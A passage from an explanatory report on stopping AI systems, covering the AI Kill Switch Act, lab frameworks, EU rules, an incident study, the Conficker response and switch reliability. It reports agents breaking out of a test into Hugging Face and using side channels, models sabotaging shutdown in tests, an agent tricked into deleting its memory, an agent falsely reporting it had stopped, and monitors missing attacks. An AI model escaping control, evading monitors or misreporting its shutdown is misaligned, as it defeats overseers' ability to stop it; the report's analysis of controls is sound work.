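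The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. In June, Anthropic wanted a statutory process roughly like this. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

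Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company just over the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so even the lower fine could exceed that income. The same fine would be a much smaller share of the largest developers' income.

### What the bill means by a system

The bill defines an "artificial intelligence system" as artificial intelligence or any "system, software, hardware, tool, or other utility" that operates autonomously by using it. That could be a model, an app, an agent program or a robot. The wide definition makes it hard for a company to avoid the bill by arguing that its product is only software built around a model. But an order to shut down "the system" would be unclear about which of these has to stop, unless the Secretary specified it.

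The invoice agent's program fits the definition because it is software that operates autonomously by using AI. The firm that owns it would still be exempt, because it does not offer the agent to anyone else or earn $500 million from it. But a large software company that sells a coding agent built on another developer's model could be covered. It would then need to be able to stop inference on a model it does not run. It could stop its own product from calling the model, but only the developer could stop inference on the model itself.

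Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reads the bill similarly in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. She thinks it targets model developers and the companies that first build systems on their models, with most of the burden falling on the developers. She says some businesses already ask for comparable shutdown abilities in their contracts with AI suppliers, because they cannot themselves shut down a system that runs on someone else's computers.

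### Would it have reached the July attack?

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), they claim the bill addresses the problems behind both that attack and the June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text gives limited support to either claim.

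The bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to third parties, and OpenAI never offered its internal research model to anyone. Broadband Breakfast concludes that internal models are outside the bill. On a broader reading, OpenAI could be a covered company because it sells other models. It would then have to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". The definition of covered technology depends only on what the computing cost, so OpenAI would also need a working off switch for its expensive internal models.

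The government probably still could not have ordered OpenAI to use it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The bill defines red-teaming as happening in "a controlled environment", and a government lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once agents had reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the July test was clearly structured. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, which seems to be the better reading.

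The exclusion for testing might mean that the bill misses the 700 agents that broke into another company but covers the OpenAI agent that questioned an outside chatbot in September, since training is arguably not testing. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. The exclusion would probably apply to those tests too, even though Lieu cited unauthorised hacks by advanced models as a reason to pass the bill this year.

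The definition of "covered incident" needs some exclusion for tests. Otherwise, a developer would have to report an incident every time a model sabotaged shutdown in a deliberate test, and might stop testing. Congress could limit the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. The Secretary could not make that change alone, because the power to update definitions does not extend to this one.

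The bill also fits the June case poorly. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was arguably red-teaming. The model had not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and nobody had reported any damage. The Secretary could have argued that the model was pursuing a goal Anthropic did not intend, but this would stretch "loss of control" to include a user jailbreaking a model.

### Would it reach an open model run by someone else?

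Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an article republished on his office's website, he calls them "a difficult problem" because people can download them and change them however they like.

The text also covers companies that operate a technology and offer it to others, even if they didn't train it. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year from running an open model for customers could be covered if developing the model had used enough computing power. The Secretary could order that company to stop, but the model would keep running everywhere else.

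The bill would probably not cover the developer if it only published the weights, because a covered developer must offer the technology through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a download page does not fit that description well. If the developer also ran its own paid service, the bill could require it to shut that service down, but not to stop copies run by other people. Small hosts would fall below the revenue threshold, as would a criminal gang with its own machines, and the gang would be unlikely to obey an order even if the bill covered it.

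The Secretary could narrow this gap by issuing a rule that changes the definitions to cover smaller hosts. One factor to consider in updating the definitions is how companies make their weights available.

### What the laboratories promise

The leading laboratories' safety frameworks mostly cover whether to develop or release a model. When Perez examined them in early October 2026, none committed its company to being able to stop a model already running.

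Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. In two of three scenarios about its competitors, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Version 3.4, described here, took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

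Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1, provides for withholding a model if the company judges before release that the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical level of capability until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued.

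Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard comes closer to the practical problem by requiring developers to describe how they would return a system to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each change would take to reach every endpoint. A team that did this honestly would find delays like the three minutes Pan found in a typical shutoff setting. But the standard assumes that a way to turn something off already exists and does not require anyone to build one.

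Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. Each company judges whether its own model's risks are acceptable. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it.

Companies can stop more than they promise in their frameworks. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within an evening, and OpenAI built Control Room for its research runs. On 2 September, OpenAI repeated its plans for automated shutdown to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, but did not give them the logs from the July attack, according to The Next Web. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of how well its controls work.

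The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, recommends internal controls, an internal team, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez found nothing in it about halting an AI system. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Those standards could still require building and testing a way to stop a running model.

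## Who can carry out a stop that crosses several companies?

Most of these laws and promises bind one company at a time, but stopping an agent may require several companies to act. On an escalator, any bystander can see the danger and has the right and the means to press the stop button. Perez argues that agentic AI divides these among different parties. The person who sees the harm may have no right to stop the system, an official with that right may lack the means, and the company with the means may be earning money from the system and see no reason to interrupt it.

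The table shows how they are divided in the earlier case of the fraudster who gave the invoice-paying agent false bank details.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Whom it can instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | That its money has not arrived | Nothing | Nobody |
| The firm (deployer) | The invoices, the agent's log and the bank statement | The agent program | The other companies, about its own accounts |
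| Cloud company | A rented server running normally | The server | Nobody |
| Model provider | The text of the invoices and the model's answers | The model's answers to this firm | Nobody |
| Bank | A payment to an unfamiliar account | The payment and the bank credential | Nobody |
| AI regulator | Whatever someone reports | Nothing directly | Probably nobody, over one wrong payment |

The firm is the only party that deals with all the others. If it is honest and notices the problem in time, it can arrange the whole stop with a few phone calls. The division of control among the companies matters much more when the firm hasn't noticed the problem or is itself committing the fraud. If a gang runs an agent that sends false invoices to thousands of businesses, the model provider sees the invoices, the gang's bank sees the money arriving, and the cloud company sees a customer who pays on time.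 None of them can order the others to act, and they may not be free to share what they know about a customer.

### Europe's chain of notices

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in connecting the companies involved, although only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027. Suppose an employer suspects that its hiring software rejects people because of their age. The Act then sets off the following steps:

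1. The employer suspends its own use and informs the software's provider or distributor, as well as the national authority that supervises the market.
2. If the provider has reason to think the software breaks the Act, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform its distributors and importers and the other employers using it.
3. If the authority finds a breach that creates a risk, it can give the provider up to 15 working days to act.
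4. If the provider does too little, the authority restricts or withdraws the software itself.

A provider that learns of a serious incident also has to report it, generally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died.

Several parties therefore have a duty to act, but as Perez points out, the only order the Act sets for them is the order in which they hear about the problem. It does not specify whose switch should be used first or require anyone to confirm that the software has stopped running. The company whose servers run the software is not one of these parties unless it also sells or uses the software.

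The duty to act can also shift away from the company that has the controls. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's hiring software, or substantially modifies it, becomes the legal provider, though the original developer may still be running the model. The developer must give the new provider information and "reasonably expected technical access", but mainly so that the provider can show that the software complies with the Act.

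American reporting laws have a similar gap. California requires developers of the most advanced models to tell "an authority" within 24 hours about an incident that creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither law specifies what the authority should do next.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez analysed past incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop a classification scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each classified the other 1,400 independently. He excluded 187 of these because AI was incidental to them, which left 1,213.

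In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case still counts as "no stop" because the harm was already over.

Of the 241 stops, companies decided on 76, government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms, cloud companies and the like accounted for another 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, caused only 32.

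All 972 incidents could have been stopped, at least in principle. In 340 of them, someone had a way to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, something needed to stop the system was missing, and what that was varied with the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share in which authority was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
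| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Authority was also the missing part in 87% of cases involving ordinary tools, while systems that acted largely on their own mostly lacked the technology.

"Authority missing" often means that nobody could make the operator switch the system off, not that nobody could switch it off. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it. The two models classified such cases differently in 273 of the 972 incidents, one as a missing authority and the other as an available stop that nobody used.

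#### How much the study can bear

Reporting bias is the biggest problem with the 80% figure. The database collects failures, and a company that quietly stops a system before it hurts anyone is unlikely to make the news, so the true share of dangerous AI systems that nobody stops could be far lower. Half the incidents also date from 2024 or earlier, before agents were common, and only 120 of the 1,213 involved systems that acted largely on their own.

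Machine coding is a smaller problem for this figure. In about 80% of incidents, the models gave the same classification of what had stopped the system. Among the 677 incidents that they classified identically throughout, 83% had no stop, almost the same share as overall. Matching classifications can still be wrong, however. Perez rechecked 24 cases where the models matched, mostly difficult ones, and changed the classification of five.

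The split between missing authority and missing technology is less reliable. The two models' answers on whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60% of incidents. A rule also decided many cases in advance by classifying deepfakes and other AI-made content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases in which authority was missing. Excluding those 249 cases lowers the share in which authority was missing from 80% to 67%. Classifying them as missing technology instead, because nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand, would reduce it to 41%. Whether the main obstacle is legal therefore depends heavily on how one classifies such content.

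The opposite result for physical harms and autonomous systems doesn't depend on that rule, and the gap is wide. But it comes from 64 and 35 cases, and Perez hadn't planned this comparison. Chatbots that encouraged self-harm or gave bad medical advice make up 18 of the 51 physical cases in which technology was missing.

### The Conficker worm

The database has little information on how dozens of companies might stop one program together. Companies tried this in 2009 against Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer). It had begun spreading the previous November through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and it let its unknown author control millions of other people's computers. Most of the experts who saw the danger had no control over those machines.

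The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, explains how researchers tried to cut the Conficker worm off from its author. Each day, the worm generated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for new instructions. The author needed to own only one of them. Researchers worked out the formula, calculated the lists in advance and registered the addresses first. They could not use these addresses to order the worm to delete itself, because its author had used encryption to keep anyone else from taking it over.

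The security company FireEye, working with Microsoft and others, had tried the same method against an earlier network of infected computers. After about two weeks FireEye could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control. This time a larger coalition formed, with more than 30 organisations according to Route Fifty (2011). Three companies ran the five address endings that the first version used, such as .com and .org. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) calls winning over these operators a vital step. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses worldwide, waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities quickly blocked the addresses ending in .cn. When the coalition went public on 12 February 2009, it had already registered every address for the next ten days.

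The author answered with a version that would choose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 countries' domain endings, starting on 1 April. The coalition had less than three weeks to persuade those countries' registries. Some wanted a court order before blocking an address that somebody already owned. A few said their national law did not allow what the coalition was asking, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Perez quotes one participant as saying the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Still, the vast majority cooperated, and on 1 April every address was blocked.

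#### What the coalition could not stop

By then, some infected computers had already updated themselves to the new version, because the coalition had failed to register an address on the list on 10 March and again on 17 March. In all, nearly a million computers switched despite the coalition's work.

The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. In April the author used this route to install programs that sent spam and sold fake antivirus software, and blocking the addresses did not prevent this. OpenAI's agents exposed the same weakness in July 2026, when they exchanged files by routes besides their main message board.

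The coalition also did not remove the worm. A year after it appeared, the first two versions were still on between five and thirteen million computers. Microsoft had released a removal tool in January 2009, but it did not reach people who never updated their machines, which were the most likely to be infected.

Coalition members consider it a success that the author never regained control of those computers. The Rendon Group based its study on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft, so it may be generous to them. The study suggests that publicity may have scared the author off, or that the author never planned a serious attack. The members never decided how long to continue, and some national registries later announced that they would stop blocking addresses for the newer version.

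The response to Conficker is fairly good evidence that companies can close a shared channel without a law to compel them. But the responders had advantages that might be missing in an AI emergency. A few organisations controlled most of the channel at first, the feared attack had not started, and the coalition had weeks to act. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* also calls trust critical, and many of the core members already knew each other. A model provider's security staff may not know anyone to call at a customer's bank. According to Perez, no law obliges the companies behind one AI deployment to help each other stop it.

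### Checking who gave the order

If the model provider's staff called the bank to freeze a customer's payments, the bank would have to make sure the caller was not a fraudster. Every company that accepts stop commands is another one that an impostor could try to deceive.

Some agents are easy to fool in this way. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. One researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the researcher's account number had not changed and refused to cooperate.

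The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. This time the agent accepted the name and obeyed an order to shut down. It also deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access. The agent therefore had weaker protection against strangers' commands than the Conficker worm had.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord, but a bank or a cloud company would not recognize the number. In the tests of coding agents described earlier, most models nearly always obeyed a stop request when they could check a digital signature. The same signature could work across companies if they agreed beforehand whose signatures to accept.

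A genuine signature proves only who sent the command, so the recipient must also check what that person is allowed to stop. The bookkeeper might be allowed to stop the invoice agent but not every program the firm runs. Perez argues that these checks should happen outside the agent, so that the agent can't decide whether an order applies to it or disable the mechanism that enforces the order.

Strict checks can block the first person to see the danger, who may have no credentials. In one scenario in Perez, an agent lets a kitchen oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. A sensible compromise is to ask for less proof when a stop is easy to reverse. The bank could hold Friday's payment for an hour after a worried phone call from the supplier, then check with the firm. Deleting an agent's files is harder to reverse, so a phone call should not be enough to authorize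 it.

### Checking that everything has stopped

An agent's own report is poor evidence that it has stopped. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher pressed an agent to delete its information about the researcher and leave the server. The agent wrote more than a dozen times that it was "done responding", and then answered the next person who wrote to it, because it had no way to mute itself. It also reported that a record was gone, but it had removed the names only from its files, and they remained in the conversation it was still processing.

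The Conficker coalition used a better method, pointing the addresses it had registered at its own servers so that infected computers calling for instructions reached the coalition instead. It counted these calls to estimate each day how many machines still carried the worm. Members also compared each day's list with the addresses they had blocked, and caught several omissions at the last moment.

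A company could do something similar with an agent. After the bank cancels the agent's credential, it can keep recording the requests it refuses. If requests keep arriving, a copy of the program is still running somewhere, perhaps on a server the firm has forgotten. If no requests arrive, that is weaker evidence that the agent has stopped, because it may be waiting for a scheduled job or may have found another route, as Conficker did.

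For the invoice agent, each company can vouch only for its own part. The cloud company can confirm that the server is off and will not restart, the provider can confirm that no requests are arriving under the firm's key, and the bank can confirm that no payments are waiting. Somebody has to collect these answers and notice if one is missing, and the firm is the natural choice because it is a customer of all three. If the firm is under suspicion, no law assigns that job to anyone else.

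## Would several partial switches work better than one?

Before its agent pays the first invoice, the firm could settle much of this by asking the bank, the cloud company and the model provider how each would stop its part, whose request it would accept, and how it would confirm the stop. TechTarget advises companies to consider writing such abilities into supplier contracts before any law requires them.

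Perez wants the law to require something similar. His proposal has two layers, modelled on climate policy, which tries to limit warming and prepares for the warming that happens anyway. The first makes it more likely that people can stop a dangerous system. The second prepares for a stop that comes too late, reaches only part of the system or meets resistance.

### Preparing to stop

In the first layer, every company that controls a stopping point has to keep its stop working and use it when ordered. A plan agreed before deployment binds all of them. For the invoice agent, the plan might require the bank to block the credential before the cloud company shuts down the server, so that a restarted program cannot pay anyone.

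In an emergency, a public agency could also order cloud companies, gateways and model hosts to interrupt a specified activity. The agency would give its reasons and spare other users as far as possible, and the order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The agency would also set the conditions for restarting and name who certifies that they are met. Anthropic's models came back in June and July in roughly this way, after a repair and tests, but no law required that process.

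Shutdown measures can also vary in severity. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they run, describes an off switch with four settings. The provider can slow access, suspend one customer, retire a version of the model with notice, or shut down the whole platform in a catastrophe. Four vendors offer parts of this. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, escalates from slowing a customer's access to suspending and then ending it. The AI Kill Switch Act also provides for graded measures.

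A mild setting makes it less disruptive to act on a weak suspicion, but it can be too mild to prevent harm. Slowing the invoice agent to one request an hour would still let it pay a fraudster by the end of the day.

### Preparing for a failed stop

For the invoice agent, the most useful second-layer measure is a delay before an action becomes final. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable. If the bank had held payments to new account details for 24 hours, the firm could still have cancelled the 950-euro payment on Wednesday afternoon. Perez would require delays only where the possible harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

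Perez proposes that physical equipment have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use, so the child alone with the overheating oven would not need an account.

Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. They would also keep copies of essential records where the agent cannot change them, and test that they can restore them. The agency that orders the stop would need its own plan for working without the systems it might shut down.

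The backups have to be independent of the system being stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that redundancy can keep essential services running during a shutdown, but extra copies of a dangerous process make that process harder to interrupt. If a hospital's backup is the same model from another cloud company, the hospital loses both its main system and its backup when the developer withdraws the model.

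### Permission that runs out

Most AI systems run until somebody halts them. They could instead run only while somebody keeps renewing their permission, as they would under the proposed chip licences. Many process plants already work in a similar way, moving towards their safe state when they lose power or a signal.

The firm could ask its bank for a credential that expires every evening. Each morning the bookkeeper would read the agent's log and issue a new credential to the server that is supposed to be running. If the firm had accidentally restored a second copy of the agent elsewhere, that copy would lose access overnight, even if nobody knew it existed.

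Renewal also has drawbacks. If the bookkeeper is ill, suppliers get their money late, and if the bank's renewal service breaks down, every customer's agent stops at once. A bookkeeper who approves each morning without reading the log adds very little safety. Perez similarly notes that the value of renewal for chips depends on who decides and on what evidence. Renewal suits payments, which can usually wait a day, but it would be a poor choice for software that monitors patients in intensive care.

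### The arithmetic of five switches

Extra switches help if any one of them can stop the whole system, but they can hurt if all of them must work together to stop it. Suppose there are five switches that each work 95% of the time and fail independently. If any one is enough, the stop fails only when all five fail, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. If all five are needed, the chance that they all work is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which is worse than one equally reliable switch that stops the whole system.

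Until the agent in the earlier example sends its 2,400-euro instruction, the firm can block it by disconnecting the bank tool, shutting down the server or having the bank block the credential. Any one of these is enough. But if the hypothetical provider tries to stop its model by closing its five datacentres, it has to close all of them, because one left open can still carry 96,000 sessions.

More switches also mean more accidental trips. If each of five independent switches has a 1% chance of tripping wrongly in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. When the switches are alternatives, any wrong trip halts everything.

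Fear of false alarms can make a stop less useful. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. According to Perez, it put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

Safety engineers often compromise by requiring two signals to agree or giving each necessary part a backup. The table shows what each arrangement would achieve with the same assumed figures.

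| Arrangement | Chance that the stop works | Yearly chance of a wrong trip | What a wrong trip halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch for everything | 95% | 1% | Everything |
| Five switches, all needed | 77% | 4.9% | One part |
| Five switches, any one enough | 99.99997% | 4.9% | Everything |
| Five switches, any two enough | 99.997% | 0.1% | Everything |
| Five necessary parts, each with a backup switch | 98.8% | 9.6% | One part |

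The 0.1% figure is too high because it includes any two wrong trips in the same year, even months apart. Requiring two of the five looks like the best compromise, provided the second signal does not take too long to arrive.

The 95% figure is an assumption and may be too high. In Yan's hand-picked cases, most attempts to stop coding agents did not fully contain the problem.

### When switches fail together

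The one-in-3.2-million figure also depends on the protections failing independently, which is hard to achieve. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate protections can fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure, institutions or information.

Suppose that in 1% of emergencies a single fault, such as a broken login system, disables all five switches, while each still works 95% of the time overall. The stop, which needs only one working switch, would then fail in about 1 in 100 emergencies, compared with 1 in 3.2 million if the switches failed independently.

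If all five switches are needed, the same fault slightly improves the odds, from 77% to about 81%, because failures that happen together leave more occasions when every switch works. If the switches always failed together, five would be as reliable as one.

A shared alarm can be a much bigger problem than a shared login. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, with 40 simulated attacks and ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. It must have caught the other 12 at least once, so its average detection rate was at least 23% per trial. At that rate, ten independent trials would have missed at most about three attacks, not 20. Repeating the check did little for attacks that the monitor was bad at detecting, and if five switches all depended on its alarm, an attack it missed would trigger none of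 them.

Several switches can also fail together because a person usually has to decide to use them. Pilots whose landing approach becomes unstable are supposed to break off and try again, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which they did so only about 3% of the time. The control worked and the rules required pilots to use it, so adding more controls would not have helped.

A central button that triggers all five switches can also make them all fail together. If the button works 95% of the time and nobody can operate the switches separately, the chance of a shutdown can't exceed 95%, even if any one switch would be enough. If all five are needed, that chance falls from 77% to about 74%. Companies that want one button should therefore keep the separate controls and practise using them.

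### Should one authority give the order?

One office could have the power to make every company use its own switches, which would create a single authority without a single switch. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act want the Secretary of Homeland Security to have that power. In the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argues that the government must be able to shut AIs down when they threaten national security. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to act "before a crisis forces the question". Kelly reports that in Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones wants ministers to be able to halt a runaway system before it compromises critical infrastructure.

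The practical case for one authority is speed and clear responsibility. If one office can give the order, companies do not have to wait for each other, and a company that profits from the system cannot simply decline.

The US government's current arrangement supports this argument. An executive order signed in June 2026 divides AI security tasks among five officials without putting any of them in charge. A week later the government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Perez notes that none of the five was involved.

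However, Perez warns that one authority over every stopping point would have to handle all the coordination. It would need a working communication line to each company, a correct order of steps, and a way to check that each part had stopped. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that, even under the bill, the government would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. A single authority would also still need partial switches that exist and work.

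#### The fear of misuse

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the June order legally plausible but objects that it followed no standards or defined process. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic earlier that year. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks defended it as a reluctant last resort after a trusted partner demonstrated a serious jailbreak and Anthropic refused to act.

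Outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment. Published standards would make that easier to judge, whoever has the power. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein, who also does not reject a central power altogether, wants Congress to write the standards and the process.

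#### The fear of a built-in weakness

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* rejects a mandatory switch. It argues that the switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit, and that banks, power grids and water systems will increasingly depend on the agents it could turn off. It also argues that foreign governments are unlikely to buy American agents that the US government can order offline.

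In 1993, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the government. A year later, a researcher found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while locking the government out. CyberScoop incorrectly presents the flaw as a way for unauthorised people to exploit the government's access. The case is better evidence that people can defeat a mandatory control than that unauthorised people will take it over.

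Perez describes a case that fits the warning better and shows that emergency controls can become targets. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. The investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

The bill would add less of this risk than CyberScoop suggests. Anthropic could already withdraw Fable 5 within an evening, so that way of turning off a model exists whether or not Congress acts. The bill lets the Secretary order a company to use such controls, but it does not give the government its own remote button, which would be a much more attractive target.

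Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network answers the commercial objection by comparing the controls to brakes, which let cars go fast. He argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors cannot. He may be right about customers who operate the controls themselves. But after the June order, some companies looked for suppliers outside the United States because someone else had used the controls.

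The worry about banks and water systems is serious, but an ordinary outage could also take their agents offline. This risk is a good reason to require the minimum services in Perez's second layer before anyone needs to order a shutdown.

On balance, one office should be able to order a shutdown, under published rules and with quick court review, while each company keeps and tests its own controls. Sobel's proposed amendment came fairly close to this for datacentres, with one minister giving the order, drills for operators and access to the High Court.

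### What makes a system hard to unplug

Both sides of this argument can exaggerate how much distribution matters. Sienicki and Sienicki write that spreading an AI system over many machines and organisations does not make it inherently uncontrollable. Isolation between its parts, monitoring, and shutdown procedures agreed between the organisations can all keep it stoppable. For example, Anthropic's June withdrawal reached customers through several cloud companies within hours, although Anthropic still controlled the weights and knew which companies to call.

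In *Can't we just unplug it?*, the researcher Oliver Sourbut lists six properties that make it difficult to unplug an AI that has become too dangerous. Only one of them, robustness, is directly about having many parts. The last column of the table matches each property with a measure from the layered approach.

| Property | Why unplugging is hard | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The damage happens before anyone can react | Automatic limits, and delays before actions become final |
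| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices the danger in time | Permission that expires without a proper review |
| Robustness | The system survives the loss of any one part | A complete list of copies, with a stop for each |
| Dependence | People need the system, or are attached to it | Backups that work without it |
| Defence | The system can act against whoever tries to stop it | Controls that it cannot reach |
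| Expansionism | The system copies itself or grows | Limits on the machines, money and credentials it can get |

A system with enough of any one property can be very hard to unplug. Sourbut is also less optimistic than the last column suggests. He thinks faster shutdown would help only a little against rapidity, and he finds it unclear how anyone could reduce robustness, since engineers deliberately build it in to keep services available. He thought the AI systems of the time could not create such redundancy for themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed a crude form of it when other agents took over the work of coordinators that had stopped.

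Sourbut expects dependence, including emotional dependence on AI companions, to cause trouble soonest. He asks who "we" are when people talk about unplugging a system, because anyone who benefits from it has a reason to resist. More switches would not help if the companies that control them, or the public, wanted the system to stay on.

### Where one switch is enough

A single switch is well defined when one party controls everything the switch has to stop and nothing dangerous continues elsewhere. The clearest example is a model that runs on a cluster its operator owns and shares with no other customers, and that cannot send anything outside the cluster. Cutting the cluster's power stops the model and every agent that uses it. The weights remain on disk, so the operator also has to control who can restart the model.

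A switch for the test cluster could cover everything in many tests of unreleased models, if the cluster is actually isolated. OpenAI's July tests looked isolated but were not, and once the agents had broken into Hugging Face, such a switch would no longer have covered everything.

Outside the laboratory, a manual cut-off on an oven or a factory robot can also be enough if the only danger comes from the machine in front of the person pressing it. Blocking the invoice agent's bank credential is a well-defined switch for stopping future payments, but it does not cancel Friday's payment.

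Even an isolated cluster should have a second way to cut the power. If two independent switches each work 95% of the time, at least one will work in 99.75% of emergencies. Adding the second switch raises the yearly chance of a mistaken shutdown from 1% to about 2%. During a test, a mistaken shutdown usually means repeating a few hours' work.
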